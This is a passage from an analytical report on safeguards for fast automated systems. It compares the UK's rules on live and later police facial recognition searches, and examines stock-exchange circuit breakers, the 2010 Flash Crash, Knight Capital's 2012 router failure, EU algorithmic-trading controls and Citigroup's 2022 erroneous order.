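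They failed partly because a match from a later search is harder to check. Police usually use live cameras to find people whose names they already know, so a passport can show that they have stopped the wrong person. In a later search, police have only a face, and the software supplies the name. Williams's identity papers could only confirm that he was the man the software had named, so to clear himself he needed evidence of where he had been 15 months earlier.

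The line-up was a weak check for a related reason. The software had picked Williams because he looked like the man in the recording, and the contractor then looked for the same resemblance. Repeating that comparison adds little evidence, however long the reviewer takes. An alibi or phone records would have been independent evidence. Detroit accepted much of this when it settled with Williams in 2024, paying him $300,000 and agreeing that its officers would no longer arrest people based solely on a face match or a line-up that follows directly from one.

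These cases are strong evidence that having time to check a match does not ensure that anyone checks it, but they provide very little evidence about whether later searches are riskier than live ones. American police rarely match faces live, so almost any wrongful arrest involving facial recognition there will follow a later search. Arrests also leave court records and lead to lawsuits, while someone the police stop for five minutes and release may never tell anyone. Nobody knows how many American arrests followed a face match, so nobody can calculate what share were wrongful.

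The Thompson and Williams cases also come from countries with different police practices, and a British force might have handled the Detroit match better. A fair comparison would need figures from one country, for both live and later searches, on how many matches police acted on, how many were wrong, and what happened to the people concerned. The Met publishes some of these figures for live searches. The Home Office would first have to count the errors in the 25,000 monthly searches on the national database.

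### Rules that leave out speed

The Home Office did not build its consultation around the difference between live and later use. Its questions covered all three uses together, because it wanted a law that would also fit future ones. It proposed instead to judge how far a search intrudes on privacy by factors such as these:

- how serious the harm is that police want to prevent or detect;
- how many people the search affects;
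- whether it takes place in public or in private;
- whether the police act openly or covertly, and with or without consent;
- whether the aim is to locate someone, identify them or infer something about them;
- whether somebody first collected the images for another purpose, such as passports.

The list does not include the delay between capturing a face and searching for it. The closest factor is whether police are locating or identifying someone, since live cameras mostly locate people the police already know.

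This approach can be stricter on the search that the EU treats more leniently. Suppose police scan 13,000 people at a station to find one murder suspect, and a month later search recordings of another 13,000 people at the same station to find a shoplifter. The AI Act puts much tighter conditions on the first search. The British factors make the second harder to justify, because the place and the number of people are the same but the crime is far less serious. That seems right on privacy grounds.

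But the factors measure intrusion, not how little time officers have to check a live match. The Home Office deals with errors separately, through testing and a new oversight body, but neither can help an officer on the street with a doubtful alert.

The courts also differ from the Home Office on numbers. The Home Office treats the number of people affected as a factor in its own right. In an earlier case against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal held that live matching had a negligible effect on a passer-by whom the software did not match, and that this effect did not become weightier because many others experienced it too. A new statute could settle the disagreement.

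Urgency does affect who must approve a search. Under guidance from the College of Policing, which sets standards for officers in England and Wales, a superintendent normally authorises live use. In an emergency, such as an imminent threat to life, an inspector may do so, and a superintendent must then confirm or stop the operation as soon as practicable. Here, the speed of the events police are responding to relaxes the requirement. The consultation also asked whether some uses should need permission from an independent body, which the AI Act already requires for live identification.

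### What the public accepts

In a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, 81% said that later searches were always or usually acceptable, compared with 59% for live use to fight crime. The gap may reflect public support for a distinction based on speed, though other answers in the same survey complicate that interpretation.

| Use | Always or usually acceptable | Never acceptable |
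|---|---|---|
| Later searches | 81% | 1% |
| Live, to find vulnerable people | 66% | 5% |
| Live, to fight crime | 59% | 8% |
| Phone app on the street | 50% | 11% |

Support for live use was seven points higher when its purpose was to find vulnerable people, although the cameras work at the same speed. The phone app had the least support, although it checks one person at a time. When the survey asked about particular offences, the gap in support between live and later use shrank to between two and seven points. Support varied much more by offence, falling for live use from 88% for terrorism to 56% for antisocial behaviour.

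The general question may have led people to imagine different situations for live and later searches. A later search brings to mind a crime that has already happened and a picture of the person who did it, while a live camera films everyone. When the survey named the same crime for both, most of the difference disappeared. This suggests that people care more about why the police are searching than about when they do it.

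### The November 2026 response

On 4 November 2026 the government published its response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), which promises a statute covering police and other public bodies, with a single independent regulator. According to the ministry's announcement that day, forces will have to use independently tested technology, and the regulator will be able to ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The ministry has also tested a new algorithm for later searches, which it describes as free of bias and will offer to forces from 2027.

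One of the promised rules would let police use facial recognition only when they "believe wanted people could be present in an area". This condition makes sense for a street camera but little sense for a search of custody images, so in practice it restores part of the distinction between live and later use. It may not restrict live use much, because the average watchlist has more than 15,000 entries and officers could believe this about almost any busy street in London. A requirement that a particular person is likely to be there would be much stricter, and the Met already applies one when it acts on specific intelligence.

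Critics want tighter limits on live cameras in particular. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, wants the Met to stop live use immediately and Parliament to limit it to "the most serious and urgent crime purposes". SC Media reports that Big Brother Watch has urged the Met to halt deployment until Parliament legislates. According to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, civil liberties groups call the technology "intrusive" and "indiscriminate". The complaint that it is indiscriminate would apply equally to a search of stored footage from the same street.

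William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, broadly supports the plans. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the regulator will have enough money. He has also seen police forces run live deployments in different ways. These gaps matter more in Britain than they would under the AI Act, because a list of factors gives officers little guidance until someone says how much weight to give each one.

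Webster expects police to build facial recognition into existing camera networks, body-worn cameras and drones. The Met already keeps most footage from its live deployments for up to 31 days. If a permanent network did the same, police could scan a crowd live in the afternoon and search the recording that night. A rule that covered only live or only later searches would then leave them free to use the other kind.

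## Market-wide halts and price limits on stock exchanges

Circuit breakers on stock exchanges respond only to price movements, whoever causes them. Unlike the EU's ban on live face matching, they do not depend on how fast a system works.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by more than 22%, according to tastylive's *Stock market circuit breakers explained*. Some of the selling came from investors using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. It was the largest one-day percentage fall in the Dow's history, even though people on exchange floors still carried out most trades and the market was slow by today's standards. The New York Stock Exchange introduced circuit breakers the next year, according to Fortune's *Wall Street circuit breakers explained* (2020).

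During a halt, an exchange stops matching buyers with sellers, but traders can usually still place, change and cancel orders. Trading then restarts with an auction, in which the exchange sets a single price for the orders that have built up.

Suppose investors want to sell 1,000 shares at whatever price they can get, and the only buyers present want 200 shares at $24 and 800 at $15. Without a halt, the sellers receive $16,800. If a halt gives other investors time to bid $23 for 1,000 shares, the auction that reopens trading can sell them all at that price, for $23,000. The halt helps only if such buyers exist. If bad news has convinced everyone that the shares are worth $15, the shares will sell for about $15 after the halt too.

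### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their staffs' report.

By 2:30 that afternoon, worries about European government debt had pushed the Dow down about 2.5%. Orders to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

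| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells very rapidly, sell about 2,000 E-minis they had bought earlier; the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
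| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes; the price steadies and soon begins to rise |
| About 2:51 | The selling program stops |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The mutual fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell about 900 in the next. If volume then doubled because high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, the program would aim to sell 1,800, even though no new investor wanted to buy. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price.

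The five-second pause came from a safeguard called Stop Logic. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that Stop Logic pauses the E-mini when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6% at that day's level. A person can hardly work out in five seconds why a market is falling. The pause probably helped by collecting orders for an auction, as in the example of the 1,000 shares, and the regulators add that it gave algorithms time to reset. The pause did not stop the program that had started the trouble, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and sold most of the rest while the price was rising. Fast selling alone therefore does not explain the crash, and the shortage of buyers mattered at least as much.

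Pauses made things worse in the market for individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. The staff had sensible questions, such as whether the price data were wrong and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, but the exchanges stayed open while staff looked for answers. Orders from ordinary investors kept arriving, and almost nothing was left to trade against except "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that firms post only because they must always quote something. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

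Each firm had acted prudently, and together they removed the buyers. An exchange-wide halt avoids this because it stops the incoming orders as well.

That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, but one who had sold it for $17 did not. Traders told the regulators that they had been less willing to trade because they didn't know which trades would stand. The power to undo transactions limits the damage, but it can also keep buyers away while prices are falling if people can't predict how officials will use it.

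### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and his co-authors had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders because they traded most often and held few contracts relative to the number they traded. Together the 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

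In a 2014 draft of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". These traders often took the last contracts available at one price just before the price moved. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34% of the purchases that accepted an existing offer to sell. Their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts before a price rise and 15% just after it. Their selling followed a similar pattern when prices fell. In a calm market, this trading only makes a small price change happen slightly sooner, but during heavy selling it speeds up the fall and leaves slower traders with worse prices.

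The version published in 2017 is more cautious about cause and effect, and its main result complicates the case for regulating traders by their speed. Kirilenko and colleagues found little evidence that the high-frequency traders changed their pattern of trading when prices collapsed on 6 May. They had traded in much the same way on 3 May, when there was no crash. The large sale and the lack of buyers made 6 May different. The study covers only one contract over four days, so it cannot show how such traders behave in other crashes. But a speed limit aimed at unusual behaviour would probably not have singled them out that afternoon.

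### The current American rules

The market-wide rules compare the S&P 500 with its closing level on the previous day. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out three levels:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Length of halt | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day |
| 13% (Level 2) | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day |
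| 20% (Level 3) | Rest of the day | Any time |

If the index falls 7%, reopens and keeps falling, there is no further market-wide halt until it is down 13%. Options markets stop too.

In 2010 the lowest trigger for a market-wide halt was a 10% fall in the Dow, and on 6 May the index fell slightly less than that. The present rule would probably have halted the market, because the main indices were already down more than 4% when they dropped a further 5 to 6%. A 15-minute halt from about 2:45 would have covered most of the period in which shares sold for a cent.

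The SEC at first approved a simple pause for single shares. Exchanges had to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The weakness of this rule is that the pause begins only after somebody has made a bad trade. The exchanges therefore proposed a replacement in April 2011 that prevents trades outside a price band, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). The SEC approved the replacement for a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019.

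According to the official site of the LULD ("limit up, limit down") Plan, exchanges set the bands around a reference price, which is the average over the previous five minutes. They update it only when it has changed by at least 1%. Shares of large companies that closed above $3 the day before may trade up to 5% above or below the reference price. The band is 10% for most smaller companies with shares above $3, and wider for cheaper shares. For large companies, the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

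Suppose a large company's shares have a reference price of $25 at 11 a.m. They may trade between $23.75 and $26.25. A big seller fills every order to buy above $23.75 and still has 5,000 shares to sell at that price. The shares can't trade any lower, and a 15-second countdown begins. If buyers take all 5,000 shares within that time, or the seller withdraws them, trading continues. If any are left, the company's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and may extend the pause by another five. Trading then restarts, and the price may well be below $23.75 if investors now think the shares are worth less.

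The rule depends only on the price, so it applies in the same way whether the seller is a pension fund manager who phones a broker or a program that sends thousands of orders a second. A program can trade 27,000 times in 14 seconds without causing a halt if the price stays inside the band.

Pauses in single shares do depend on how fast the price moves. A share that loses 1% every five minutes never reaches a 5% band, because the reference price follows it down. Over a trading day of six and a half hours, it would lose about 54% without a pause. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes similar limits for futures, including velocity logic, which monitors price changes over extremely short intervals. Under the market-wide rule, by contrast, a 7% fall counts whether it takes three minutes or five hours.

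A price trigger lets an exchange stop the damage before anyone understands its cause. The exchange knows the price at once, whereas the SEC and CFTC needed almost five months to explain what had happened on 6 May 2010. But because the trigger depends only on price, it cannot distinguish a faulty program from bad news.

### Halts in 2015, 2016 and 2020

The price bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when shares fell sharply at the opening. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times, and 1,058 of those pauses affected just 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are funds that hold a collection of shares and trade like a share. Normally traders keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, nearly half of the funds'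 underlying holdings did not start trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange because of its safeguards against a sudden collapse. Traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said that some had traded far below the value of their holdings.

So a safeguard on one set of securities seems to have helped cause disorder in another, but that can't be the whole explanation. A fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq shares opened on schedule, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause. SEC economists found that a fund's size and usual trading volume did not predict whether it would pause. Among 20 very similar funds, they could separate those that paused from the rest by a few measures, including sudden jumps in volume and losses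 of orders.

In January 2016, China's exchanges adopted a rule that halted all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. Regulators withdrew the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to information, and added to volatility.

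The small gap between the two limits was probably part of the problem. When trading resumed after a 5% fall, a further drop of two percentage points would stop it until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had a strong reason to sell immediately. In the United States, the first two levels are six points apart, and the second also stops trading for only about 15 minutes.

Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* records that the American circuit breakers halted the whole market four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each halt came after the S&P 500 had fallen 7%. Prices did not rebound as they had in 2010. The index closed down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12% on the first three days and 5.2% on the fourth, the only day it finished above the trigger level.

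This doesn't prove that the halts failed, because investors were learning how much damage the coronavirus pandemic might do, and a pause should not prevent a fall that the news justifies. The index also never reached the 13% level, though nobody knows whether it would have without the halts. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubted that such frequent pauses were necessary during a real economic shock, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school.

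### The magnet effect

Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6.5% and a fund has to raise cash within the next few minutes. If it waits, a halt at 7% may prevent it from selling in time, so it sells at once, and its sale pushes the index closer to the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the trigger seems to attract the price.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares. This is fairly safe as long as they can sell when prices fall, but a halt would leave them stuck with both the shares and the debt. As a halt becomes likely, they cut their holdings, and more pessimistic investors buy the shares at a lower price. Near the price that triggers a halt, volatility rises steeply, trading surges, and large falls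 become more likely relative to large rises. In an earlier draft, Chen and colleagues state that having a breaker makes prices more likely to reach the trigger.

The published paper reports that market data support the model's predictions. This does not mean that exchanges should abolish breakers. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), Chen and his co-authors say that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It does more harm when people trade to share risk, because a halt prevents useful trades, and more good when they speculate irrationally.

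*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) also found a magnet effect in a small group of shares that had their own price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards those ceilings was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the level that triggers a market-wide halt. The small sample makes the exact figure unreliable, but the result suggests that two safeguards can strengthen each other's side effects.

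The best evidence on the other side is still the five-second trading pause of 2010. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, says the pause let traders enter, change and cancel orders, which brought in the missing buyers and led to the recovery. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators reached much the same conclusion. The E-mini fell 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it. Kirilenko and his co-authors recommended wider use of short pauses followed by an organised reopening, and preferred them to taxes or limits on fast traders. This one episode is not conclusive, because prices might have recovered at that moment anyway.

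The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled. The E-mini pause depended on orders about to execute, so traders had little chance to see it coming, and it lasted only five seconds. In China, everyone could watch the index approach a published limit, and anyone who acted too slowly lost access to the market until the next day, so the magnet effect should be much stronger there. The falls also had different causes. A pause can fix the temporary lack of buyers that caused the 2010 fall, but it can't change the news that caused the 2020 fall.

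*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, proposes reducing the magnet effect by halting trade when volatility reaches a set level, so that investors no longer have a fixed price to race towards. The length of a halt is harder to choose. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee agreed that the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but warned that it might be too short after a major news event. Software can place new orders in five seconds, but people who need to read the news and decide what a company is worth may need the full 15 minutes. However, a longer halt gives traders more reason to sell before it starts.

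## Controls on trading firms' own algorithms

An exchange halts trading only after orders have executed and moved prices, so regulators also require trading firms to check the orders their own software sends. One of the costliest failures of these checks happened at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

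The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a program for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code so its customers could take part. The code ran on the firm's router, which splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to different exchanges.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left it on its servers. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The new 2012 code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The technician who installed this code in late July missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

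On 1 August seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth server the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. If a customer wanted 100 shares, Power Peg could buy 100, then another 100, and keep buying. From 212 customer orders it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

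Nobody can review 1,480 trades a second, but Knight had a chance to find the fault before the first trade. Starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff saw the problem at the opening, when a huge position began building in an account for trades that the system could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, which it would have passed in less than a second at the average rate that morning, but no automatic control enforced the limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians tried to fix the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven working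 servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

The average loss was about $115 a trade, which allows a rough comparison of the two causes.

| Trades per second | Time until stopped | Trades | Loss at $115 a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,480 (actual) | 45 minutes | 4 million | $460 million |
| 1,480 | 1 minute | 89,000 | $10 million |
| 14.8 | 45 minutes | 40,000 | $4.6 million |
| 14.8 | A full trading day | 346,000 | $40 million |

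A router a hundred times slower would still have lost $40 million if left running all day, four times as much as the real router would have lost in its first minute. The figures for shorter runs are probably too high, because Knight's trades pushed prices against the firm as they accumulated. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

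The SEC blamed speed for turning a manageable error into an extreme event, but most of the failures it listed had nothing to do with speed. It thought a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the episode. It also found that technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. That was the decision that mattered after 9:30, and it did not require reviewing individual trades.

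### The Market Access Rule

Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks on orders before they reach it. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also catch likely mistakes, such as orders with an abnormal price or size, a burst of orders too large in total, or apparent duplicates. Brokers must check customers' orders even when customers trade directly through the broker's connection. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

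The rule applies regardless of how fast a broker trades. A firm that sends a few large orders a day needs a capital limit as much as one that sends thousands a second, because a single mistyped order can exceed that limit.

The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year by August 2012, and Knight did have checks. Most of them examined orders before they entered the router, and the 212 customer orders at that stage were ordinary, with nothing to justify blocking them. The router then generated the faulty orders, and Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving it. Comparing the number of shares going in with the number coming out would have exposed the fault almost immediately. A check on any automated system has to come after the last point at which the system can change what it does.

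Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, and even the risk of such losses had not made the firm careful enough. In October 2011, one of its desks had mistakenly traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

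### How EU law defines high-frequency trading

EU law uses speed to define a regulated class of traders. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), usually called MiFID II, is the main EU law on investment firms and trading venues. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which software decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, and treats high-frequency trading as a narrower class within it.

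The FCA (Financial Conduct Authority), Britain's markets regulator, reproduces the narrower definition in a glossary entry, the FCA's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*. A firm's trading must meet three conditions:

- it uses infrastructure that minimises delays, such as computers placed next to the exchange's own;
- its system starts, generates, routes or executes orders without human intervention in each one;
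- it sends a large number of messages during the day, meaning orders, quotes or cancellations.

Article 19 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, headed *High frequency algorithmic trading technique*, sets numerical thresholds for the last condition. A firm meets it by sending an average of at least two messages a second in any single financial instrument, such as one company's shares, or at least four a second across all instruments on a trading venue. Britain's version, amended since Britain left the EU, keeps the figure of two. Firms should check at least monthly whether they have crossed a threshold, according to guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017).

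Two messages a second adds up to 61,200 in a trading day of eight and a half hours, far more than a person could type. But the rate is not based on any estimate of how fast people can review orders. Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFID II MiFIR series* describes two ways ESMA considered in 2014 to define the class of firms covered. One was a fixed message rate, based on the German rules of the time. The other would have covered firms whose orders typically lasted less time than the median order on the same venue. Under that test, a firm could have entered the class without changing anything, because its competitors had become slower. A fixed rate is easier for firms to apply, but it does not adjust as technology improves.

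The average also hides short bursts. Suppose a faulty program sends a million messages about one share in an hour, and the firm sends nothing else that month. Over 21 trading days, the firm averages about 1.6 messages a second, which is below both thresholds. The test is much better suited to identifying firms that normally trade fast than to finding a firm that is about to flood a market by accident.

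This weakness is less serious because the main safeguards don't depend on the test. Article 17 of MiFID II requires trading limits, testing and monitoring for all algorithmic trading. High-frequency firms must also keep accurate, time-sequenced records of every order, including cancelled ones, and they lose some exemptions from the directive. For instance, a power company that has to hold emission allowances can trade them on its own account without becoming a regulated investment firm, unless it uses a high-frequency technique.

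The EU uses speed mainly to decide who needs a licence and who must keep detailed records. Both uses are sensible. Investigators can reconstruct a few phone orders by asking the people involved, but they need records to reconstruct 61,200 messages because nobody could remember them all.

A firm can't avoid the general controls by having a person approve each order. Some firms argue that their trading is not algorithmic if a trader must authorise orders before they go out. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) rejects this argument because software has still chosen some features of the order. Prior approval can keep a firm out of the high-frequency class, because a person then intervenes in each order, but the firm must still have automatic limits.

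### Kill switches and five-second alerts

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets out the controls in detail. The EU has since amended MiFID II, but ESMA's 2026 briefing treats these duties as current.

The regulation requires every firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling the rest. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, so at Knight it would have left the firm with the shares it had already traded. Cancelling orders also would not by itself have stopped Knight's router from sending more. For that reason the regulation also requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

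While a firm is trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor its algorithms. Their systems must produce an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. At Knight's rate, a firm would make 7,400 trades and lose roughly $850,000 in that time, less than 0.2% of what Knight actually lost.

The European rule's five-second limit applies only to the machine. Staff must respond "in a timely manner" and take remedial action "as soon as possible", but the rule sets no specific deadline for either. A fixed deadline would be hard to set because some alerts need a phone call and others need an immediate shutdown. Still, the rule is least precise about human response, which was the slowest part of Knight's exposure window.

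Other required controls work without a human response. Firms must automatically block orders with extreme prices, values or volumes, and cap the number of messages they send. They must also count how often an algorithm has carried out its strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The counter missing from Power Peg was a similar safeguard, and a separate counter outside the faulty code might have stopped the router within seconds.

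Together these limits define an action envelope, the set of actions that people authorise in advance and a system may take without further approval. People can take weeks to set a limit that a computer then applies in microseconds.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

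The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader did not notice the error. A data feed had failed, so the software used a price of minus 1 for each unit. The one field the trader checked therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right, although other fields showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings. The trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling, and could proceed without seeing the rest. The options were to cancel everything or to override all the warnings that could be overridden, and the trader chose to override. A final window then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The first orders had been sent by 8:56:40.

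The system had waited at both windows for as long as the trader wanted, so the speed of the trading software cannot explain these mistakes. But at two seconds a warning, reading all 711 would have taken almost 24 minutes, and most repeated the same few problems with individual shares. The warning about the size of the whole order would have been the most useful, but because the data feed had failed, it showed only that the system could not find the total.

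Automatic controls stopped most of the order at successive stages.

| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Order as the trader entered it | – | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on 58 individual orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Rejection of 7 orders because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspension of 242 orders during trading | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |
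| Trader cancels the order at 9:10:30 | Everything unsold | – |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

Slow trading helped limit the damage. The trader had chosen a program that spreads sales over the day in line with normal trading volume, so in almost 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. A program that sold everything immediately would have left no time to discover the mistake. *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, an Oxford thesis, warns against a related assumption in EU law.

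The 2020 thesis argues that simple programs for carrying out orders are not necessarily less risky than other algorithms. Citigroup's program was one of these simple programs, and it worked as intended throughout while carrying out a disastrous instruction.

The people who were supposed to watch the trading did not stop it. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk's staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and making calls to find the cause, not realising that it was their own firm. A separate risk team used software that filtered out nearly all the alerts. It emailed about the problem at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

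The trader noticed an unexpected position in another system at 9:07 and found the error, but needed several attempts to cancel the order. The exposure window includes those last three and a half minutes, which are easy to overlook when planning for emergencies, as well as the ten minutes before anyone noticed.

### Hard and soft blocks

A hard block stops an order and the trader cannot override it, while a soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the 711 warnings concerned hard blocks and the rest soft ones. Citigroup's system listed both kinds together, so the serious warnings were mixed in with hundreds that traders could dismiss.

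Citigroup's London desk lacked a hard block on the total value of an order, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. The London system had a hard limit of $2 billion for each company's shares, which let through 291 orders worth $196 billion in total. It also had a soft limit of $100 million on the whole order, which was close to the right level, but the trader could override it.

Eleven days later, Citigroup added a hard block of $4 billion on total value and cut the limit for each company's shares to $250 million. It also reset a control to suspend trading in a share when its price moves by 5%. Staff had raised that threshold to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about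 its trading controls.

Even with the new block, a trader who means to sell $58 million could still send an order for $3.9 billion, more than 60 times as much, by dismissing the soft warnings. A lower limit would catch more mistakes but would also stop legitimate large orders, and staff would then have to release them or press for a higher limit. Firms therefore need both soft blocks for unusual orders and hard blocks for orders that nobody at that desk should ever send.

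European regulators reviewed such controls because of the May 2022 crash, and ESMA's briefing followed. The review found that most firms had controls, but their quality varied. ESMA regards hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. It says traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting an order or getting a colleague's consent. The 2017 regulation allows an exception for a specific trade, but only if the risk team verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

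To make soft blocks more effective, ESMA suggests requiring traders to do more than click, for example by entering the order's details again. This might have worked at Citigroup if the trader had been required to type the total value in dollars, but retyping 58 million into the same wrong box would not have helped.

### Speed bumps

Some exchanges deliberately slow down trading. The best-known example is IEX, an American exchange that sends incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre. This delays them by 350 microseconds, or 0.00035 seconds, which is too short for a person to review an order.

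Suppose a pension fund has an order on IEX to buy a share at the midpoint between the best prices to buy and sell across all exchanges, currently $20.00. The midpoint then drops to $19.98. A very fast trader sees the change and tries to sell to the fund at $20.00 before IEX updates its price. IEX delays the trader's order but not its own update to the fund's price, so the fund pays $19.98.

The delay therefore protects slower investors from faster machines. It is too short to help human review, since a person who needs 30 seconds to check an order needs about 86,000 times as long. It also doesn't reduce the number of orders. If Knight's router had sent all its orders through such a coil, they would have arrived 350 microseconds later but at the same rate. A cap on the number of orders can help a reviewer even when each one arrives instantly, while a delay helps only if it is long enough for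 the reviewer to act.

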